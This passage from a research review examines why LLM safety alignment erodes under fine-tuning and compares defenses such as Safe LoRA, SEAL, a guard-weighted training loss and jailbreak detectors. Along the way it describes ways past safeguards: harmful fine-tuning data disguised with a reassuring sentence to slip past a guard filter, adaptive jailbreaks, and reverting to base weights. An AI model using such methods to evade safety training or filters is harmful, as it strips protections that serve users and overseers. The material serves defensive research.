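$L_s$ is the fastest rate at which the safety loss can change within the allowed radius. The first bound nearly restates the assumption that such a rate exists, but it fits the safety basin. $L_s$ would be small on the floor of a basin and would jump once the radius reached the edge. However, $L_s$ covers every direction, including those fine-tuning takes, so it could be large even where random perturbations do no harm.

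In the second bound, $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned weights, and $L'_f$ limits how sharply that loss curves. The radius $\epsilon_2$ doesn't appear in the bound, which is strange because a model can't learn if its weights can't change. The proof takes a step of length $\|g\|/L'_f$ from the aligned weights, so the bound requires $\epsilon_2$ to be at least that large. The theorem doesn't state this condition.

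Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. Proxy data preserved the original behavior better when its answers came from the same source as the original data, and training on code reduced capability less than training on general instructions did. The second strategy kept the safety gap small, but the model learned less. However, their "safety" data were Orca, a collection of general tasks such as summarizing and reasoning, and they measured loss rather than refusals. The experiments therefore show how a model keeps or loses earlier training in general, but not that refusals behave the same way.

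### Do the two papers agree about similarity?

Hsiung and colleagues find that safety suffers when the safety data are similar to the customer's task. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that similarity helps safety, because they compare the original safety data with the proxy.

The theory's closest equivalent to Hsiung's similarity is context overlap, meaning the prompts that the safety and task data share. Both papers treat this kind of resemblance as harmful, but they measure it differently. A request for health tips is not a harmful prompt, so it has no overlap with the safety data, but the model's internal representation of it can still be fairly similar to those of the safety prompts.

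The papers also measure different kinds of damage. Hsiung and colleagues count unsafe answers, whereas the overlap term limits the loss of capability. Chen and colleagues write that more overlap "leads to less safety". This can follow indirectly, because a customer who wants to protect performance on the task would have to lower $\lambda$, which loosens the bound on safety. But most of Hsiung's tests used no safety data during fine-tuning, which amounts to $\lambda=0$, where the safety bound is infinite and predicts nothing. The two papers are compatible, but the theory doesn't explain Hsiung's results.

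### Is there really no free lunch?

All four theorems are upper bounds. They limit how much a model can lose, but showing that it must lose something would require a lower bound. The theorems therefore support less than Chen promised in the abstract of the 2025 talk, which was to explain "the root causes of the fundamental trade-offs between safety and capability".

The first strategy can avoid the trade-off between safety and capability. If the safety data and the task share no prompts, the limit on the capability gap is zero for any $\lambda$, so a customer with good proxy data could raise $\lambda$ and bring both gaps close to zero. This result is idealized, but it describes a common situation, since a firm that trains a model to summarize contracts uses few of the prompts found in a set of refusals. The trade-off remains for a security company whose staff need answers to questions that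 the model is trained to refuse.

The average safety loss that the first strategy constrains might also be the wrong target, because a model could keep a good average while starting to answer every question about fraud. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that fine-tuning should instead limit how often safety gets worse on individual examples.

Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame much of the loss of safety on poor training choices and reject the idea that it is inevitable. They brought unsafe answers down from 16% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. The theorems can't rule this out, because they describe a perfect solution to the training problem, which careless training doesn't reach. Better settings help honest customers but don't stop attackers, who choose their own.

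Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, object that earlier studies tested safety in "limited and seemingly random experimental settings". They want researchers to set a capability goal first and then compare safety. This seems right, since a trade-off is hard to see if nobody has checked that the model learned its task. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA, which Chen and colleagues cite as an example of the second strategy, Llama models became safer and less capable, as the theory suggests. But in one test on a Qwen model, both safety and accuracy fell.

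### Ordinary forgetting

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting. After they gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time. When they also replayed stored safety examples during fine-tuning and penalized any departure from the aligned model's original outputs, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the model solved 22% of mathematics problems instead of 24.8%.

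Replay had a small drawback. In a harder test, where a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model with replay also refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Forgetting is a simple explanation for the damage from harmless data, and it doesn't require safety to differ from other things the model has learned. The success of replay doesn't prove this explanation, because training on safety data again should help whatever the cause. Forgetting explains the damage from harmful data less well, because those data directly teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues say that such data cause a conflict in addition to forgetting.

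### What bears on "shallow"

Nearly all of this evidence concerns fragility rather than shallowness. The similarity results and the trade-off bounds could hold whether alignment had changed a model slightly or thoroughly. In the most relevant result on shallowness from Chen's own papers, Peng and colleagues moved Llama-2-7b-Chat part of the way back toward its base model, and at first it kept refusing. That counts somewhat against the idea that alignment is a thin layer that any disturbance removes.

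The best-known evidence that safety alignment is shallow comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues. They compared the probabilities that aligned and base models give to each token of a harmful answer and found that the models differ mostly in the first few tokens. When they started a base model's answer with a refusal phrase, the model usually continued to refuse, almost as if it had been aligned. Alignment seems to teach a model mainly how to begin its answer. Fine-tuning also changes the probabilities of those first tokens the most, so it can remove the refusal without altering much else.

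This might explain why training on harmless lists damages a model's safety. A refusal typically begins with words like "I cannot", and training on lists teaches the model to begin with "1." Hsiung and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting instead, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied three methods of safety training on artificial data and found that all three only minimally change the weights of a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. This is much closer to the "surface-level changes" hypothesized in the 2023 paper. But a small change to the weights isn't necessarily easy to reverse by accident, and the safety basin suggests that random changes, at least, usually don't reverse it.

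## Tests of defenses against unsafe fine-tuning and adversarial prompts

Fine-tuning removes refusals by moving a model's weights in particular directions, while random movements often do no harm. A repair might therefore only need to find and remove the damaging part of the movement. Safe LoRA, the earliest of three fine-tuning defenses in Chen's October 2025 slides, tries to do this.

### Safe LoRA: repairing the model after training

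Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start with the base and aligned versions of a model. For each layer, they subtract the base weights from the aligned ones:

$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}}.$$

$V$ contains everything that alignment changed in the layer, including ordinary instruction training, and they treat it as the direction of safety. After someone has fine-tuned the aligned model, they project each layer's update $\Delta W$ onto that direction with a matrix $C$. They replace the update with its projection if the two match poorly, as measured by the cosine between them:

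$$\Delta W\ \to\ C\,\Delta W\quad\text{if}\quad\frac{\langle\Delta W,\;C\,\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|C\,\Delta W\|}<\tau .$$

Suppose a layer has two weights instead of millions, alignment moved it in the direction (1, 0), and fine-tuning then moved it by (0.6, 0.8). The projection of the update is (0.6, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.36 / (1 × 0.6) = 0.6. This is below a threshold $\tau$ of 0.7, so (0.6, 0) replaces the update. The layer loses the 0.8 component whether it encoded something harmful or useful. An update of (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 and would pass unchanged.

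Hsu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data: 100 harmful examples, the same 100 examples mixed with 1,000 dialogues to summarize, and the harmless Alpaca dataset. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. The task score is a GPT-4 rating of general usefulness out of 10 or, for summaries, the percentage overlap with a reference summary.

Results of fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA and with Safe LoRA, from Hsu and colleagues:

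| Model and data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful | 94.9% | 6.4% | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries and harmful | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries and harmful | 20.6% | 10.3% | 49.4% | 49.0% |
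| Gemma, summaries and harmful | 93.3% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks. The exact projection was slow to compute, so the team used a shortcut, $C=VV^{T}/\|V\|$, which is about 250 times faster but depends on the length of $V$ as well as its direction. If alignment had moved the toy layer by (0.1, 0) instead of (1, 0), the exact projection would still be (0.6, 0), but the shortcut would give (0.06, 0). Safe LoRA may therefore erase most of the fine-tuning in a layer that alignment changed only slightly. For the purely harmful data, the team projected every layer, and the repaired Llama-2 scored almost exactly the same as the model before any fine-tuning, which had an attack success rate of 3.0% and a usefulness score of 6.31. Undoing the training is the right response to purely harmful data,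 but it isn't difficult.

The summary test is better evidence because fine-tuning had made the model better at the task, so there was a improvement to preserve. Llama-2 scored 34% on summaries before fine-tuning. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA replaced the updates in only seven layers, about 11% of the total, and kept nearly all of the improvement. Llama-3 needed replacements in about 35% of its layers. The method did much worse on Gemma, where a third of attacks still succeeded and the summary score fell by 3.5 points.

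The outside tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues also gave mixed results. Hsu and colleagues themselves warn that attackers who know how the method works may find a way around it.

### Choosing safer training data

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) filters the fine-tuning data instead of acting on the model's weights. It trains a selector to rank a customer's examples by how well a model trained on them would still fit a trusted safe dataset, then fine-tunes on only the highest-ranked examples, such as the top 80%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to harmful requests over those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model 69% of the time. When the team dropped examples at random instead, the figure was 56%. But in a test on another model, with only 20% of the data kept, random selection improved safety by 15.2 points and SEAL by at most 14.5. Training the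 selector took at least 14 hours, so SEAL seems hard to justify at that setting, although its selection did slightly better on the customer's task.

### A guard model that scores text as it unfolds

Filtering and SEAL either keep or drop a whole training example. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, whose authors include Chen and ShengYun Peng, the first author of the safety-basin paper, objects that one answer can contain both safe and unsafe text. It gives the example of an answer that opens with a refusal, turns harmful and then refuses again.

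They show a guard model the prompt and the first few words of the answer, then a few more, and so on. After each chunk $k$, they read off the guard's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", $a_k$ and $b_k$, and turn them into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{e^{a_k}+e^{b_k}} .$$

They call this the STAR score. It sets what the model learns from each token $y_t$ in the chunk. The loss for the token is

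$$s_k\big[-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]+(1-s_k)\,\lambda\,D_{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and the second pulls the model's predictions back toward those of the original aligned model, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If the guard gives a chunk a score of 0.9, the first term has a weight of 0.9 and the second has a weight of 0.05. At a score of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.45, so the model learns little from the chunk and mostly stays as it was.

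The main tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B as the guard. GPT-4o judged the answers to the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 paper. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 75.5% of the requests safely.

Share of safe answers after fine-tuning, as measured by the developers of the guard-model method:

| Method | Harmful data only | Mathematics with 5% harmful data | Harmful data plus trusted safe data | Mathematics, harmful and trusted safe data |
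|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 5.2% | 46.4% | 73.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 5.5% | 3.6% | 38.5% | 76.4% |
| SEAL | not tested | not tested | 7.9% | 13.0% |
| Dropping examples the guard calls unsafe | 56.4% | 41.8% | 91.5% | 83.3% |
| STAR-weighted loss | 72.1% | 85.5% | 93.0% | 86.1% |

The STAR-weighted loss ranked first in every column. It also preserved the model's accuracy on general knowledge. In the second column, the model solved 36.4% of mathematics problems, compared with 33.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

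Safe LoRA and SEAL, two earlier methods that Chen co-wrote, did badly. Without trusted safe data, Safe LoRA made almost no difference. The team attributes this to harmful training having moved the weights too little for the method to correct. Another reason may be that Hsu and colleagues projected every layer when they knew the data were harmful, whereas a provider relying on a fixed threshold doesn't know that. SEAL keeps most of the examples it ranks, which can't help much if all of them are harmful. In the last column, only a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, so SEAL could have removed all of it by dropping a fifth of the data, but the model still gave safe answers only 13% of the time.

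Plain filtering did surprisingly well when the training data included trusted safe examples, which most providers have. It came within three percentage points of the STAR-weighted loss. But a customer can disguise harmful data to get it past the filter. When the team added a reassuring sentence to the end of each harmful answer, the guard's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%. The model trained on the filtered data then gave safe answers to only 3.6% of the 330 requests, compared with 70.9% for the STAR-weighted loss. The STAR-weighted loss also worked against the trigger of three nonsense words that had evaded safety tests in 2023. With the trigger present, 89.7% of answers were safe, compared with 30.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

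One of the defenses compared came from Qi, Panda and colleagues, who had found that alignment is shallow, mainly affecting the first few tokens of an answer. Their defense strongly protects the first five tokens. With it, 35.8% of answers were safe after training on the purely harmful data, but only 5.8% were when the harmful training answers began with a longer, safe-sounding opening. The defense did much better on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which its inventors had tuned it for, with 86.7% safe answers.

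### Does the method "almost solve" the problem?

In October 2025 slides, Chen claimed that this method "almost solves" the safety problem, which is fair for the test shown there, which used purely harmful data. The model gave 249 safe answers out of 330 before fine-tuning, 16 after ordinary fine-tuning and 238 with the STAR-weighted loss, so the method prevented about 95% of the drop in safe answers. The remaining unsafe answers were mostly due to the model not being very safe to begin with. The method also worked on five other models, though these were still small, with up to eight billion parameters.

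Chen's slides list fine-tuning on harmless data as a separate risk from fine-tuning on harmful data. If a guard correctly gives every chunk of harmless data a score near 1, the second term of the loss disappears, leaving ordinary fine-tuning. The method's developers acknowledge this but present it as an advantage. All of their fine-tuning tests include either harmful examples or added safe ones, so they don't show whether the method prevents the accidental damage that most worried Chen's co-authors in 2023. Safe LoRA may work better there, since it cut attack success after training on Alpaca from 86.7% to 6.7%. However, that test crudely counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and many of those answers must have been fairly mild, because the average harm score before the repair was only 2.25 out of 5.

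The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't fill the gap. The developers prove that

$$\text{Harm}(\theta)\le\text{Harm}(\text{ref})+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}+\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the original's, and $\delta$ is the guard's worst-case miss rate. But one of the steps in their proof already establishes the bound without $\delta$, for any fine-tuned model whatever. It amounts to the observation that a model which answers like the original will be about as safe as the original. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the bound allows every answer to be harmful, and $\varepsilon$ adds up over all the tokens of an answer, so useful fine-tuning could easily exceed that.

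Chen's slides include both "almost solves" and "no free lunch", which can seem inconsistent. If "no free lunch" means that every gain in capability must reduce safety, the mathematics results count against it, because the model learned the task and ended up safer than it started. But Chen's theory allows this when the task and the safety data have no prompts in common, and grade-school mathematics has very little to do with refusals. A harder test would use a security firm's data, where the guard would give lower scores to exactly the text the firm needs the model to learn.

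On the slide, the "no free lunch" heading appears above the 2023 results, which suggests a looser meaning, that safety doesn't survive fine-tuning without extra work to protect it. On that reading, the two statements are compatible, and the extra work is moderate. The smaller guard took about 26 seconds to score 100 harmful examples on a machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, scoring a dataset the size of Alpaca would take about three and a half hours.

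### Detecting adversarial prompts

Chen's hypothesis-test framework fits jailbreaks more neatly than it fits fine-tuning. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt $x$ as

$$\phi(x)=1-p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses it. They noticed that $\phi$ changes more steeply around malicious prompts than around harmless ones. A jailbreak has to steer between the model's refusals, so a slight disturbance often spoils it.

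The detector first samples ten answers to the prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. If the prompt passes, the detector makes ten copies of the prompt's numerical representation, adds small random changes to each, and samples ten answers per copy. It uses the differences to estimate the gradient of $\phi$ and rejects the prompt if the gradient's size exceeds a threshold $t$. The team set $t$ in advance so that the detector would reject at most 5% of a set of harmless prompts.

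The detector caught 88.3% of malicious prompts across six kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2-7B-Chat and wrongly rejected 2.2% of harmless ones. On Vicuna-7B it caught 74.3%, with 3.4% false alarms. The second step helped most on Vicuna, where the first step alone caught only 29.6%. Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf guard model, did slightly better on Vicuna at 77.3%, with 4.0% false alarms, but worse on Llama-2. When attackers tailored their prompts to the detector, its success against one kind of attack on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%, but the other tailored attacks gained little.

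Because most users aren't attackers, even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% can mean that the detector rejects far more harmless requests than jailbreaks. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, then out of 100,000 prompts the detector would catch 88 of the 100 jailbreaks and reject about 2,200 harmless requests. It can also require 110 sampled answers for a single prompt, although running them in parallel greatly reduces the delay.

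Two related defenses need less computation. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) finds the tokens in a prompt that do most to make the model agree to a request, then weakens them by shrinking the numbers that represent them (IBM, *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*). *Defensive Prompt Patch* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a short, optimized instruction to the end of every query. This cut the average attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 51.5% to 3.8% without making the model less useful.

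Chen rates the computation required by the prompt patch as low, because it needs no extra queries. He rates Token Highlighter as medium, because it needs one extra query and a gradient computation, and Gradient Cuff as high. He tells providers that no single method suits everyone and that they should decide how much capability they will give up for safety. But in the published results, the prompt patch looks at least as good as Gradient Cuff despite needing less computation. The two teams used slightly different attacks, so the comparison is rough.

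### Who has to run the defense

All of these defenses work only if someone chooses to use them. They suit a fine-tuning service, which controls the training and hosts the resulting model. Shen and colleagues name such services as a main use for SEAL. In *Booster*, a set of slides on another defense, Huang (2025) assumes that the provider controls alignment and fine-tuning. Even in the tests of the STAR-weighted loss, the "malicious user" gives the data to a provider, who then applies the defense.

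Careful users of open-weight models can benefit too. Safe LoRA is particularly convenient for them because it requires no safety data or further training, only the base and aligned weights, which most developers of open models publish. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama on its own notes, for example, has good reason to use it. But someone who wants a model without refusals will leave it out, and can delete a defensive prompt just as easily.

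*LoX* (2025) presents a way for developers to hinder such misuse before release without more training. The method takes the most safety-relevant part of the change that alignment made to the weights and extends it in the same direction. In a toy version with one weight, if the base model is at 0 and the aligned model is at 1, the developer might release the model at 1.5. If fine-tuning then moves the weight back by 0.7, it ends at 0.8 instead of 0.3. In experiments, the method lowered the attack success rate after harmless or malicious fine-tuning by 11 to 54 percentage points. The researchers think it works by moving the model to a flatter region, where changes to the weights affect refusals less, which fits well with the safety basin.

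Booster also hardens the model in advance. During alignment, Huang simulates a step of harmful training and penalizes the model for how much it would learn from that step. His results show that the hardened model still learns from harmful data, but more slowly. An attacker who has the weights can keep training the model for as long as their budget allows.

Starting from the base model is a simpler way around any hardening of the aligned model. Meta released both versions of Llama-2-7B, and the base version answers most harmful requests without any attack.
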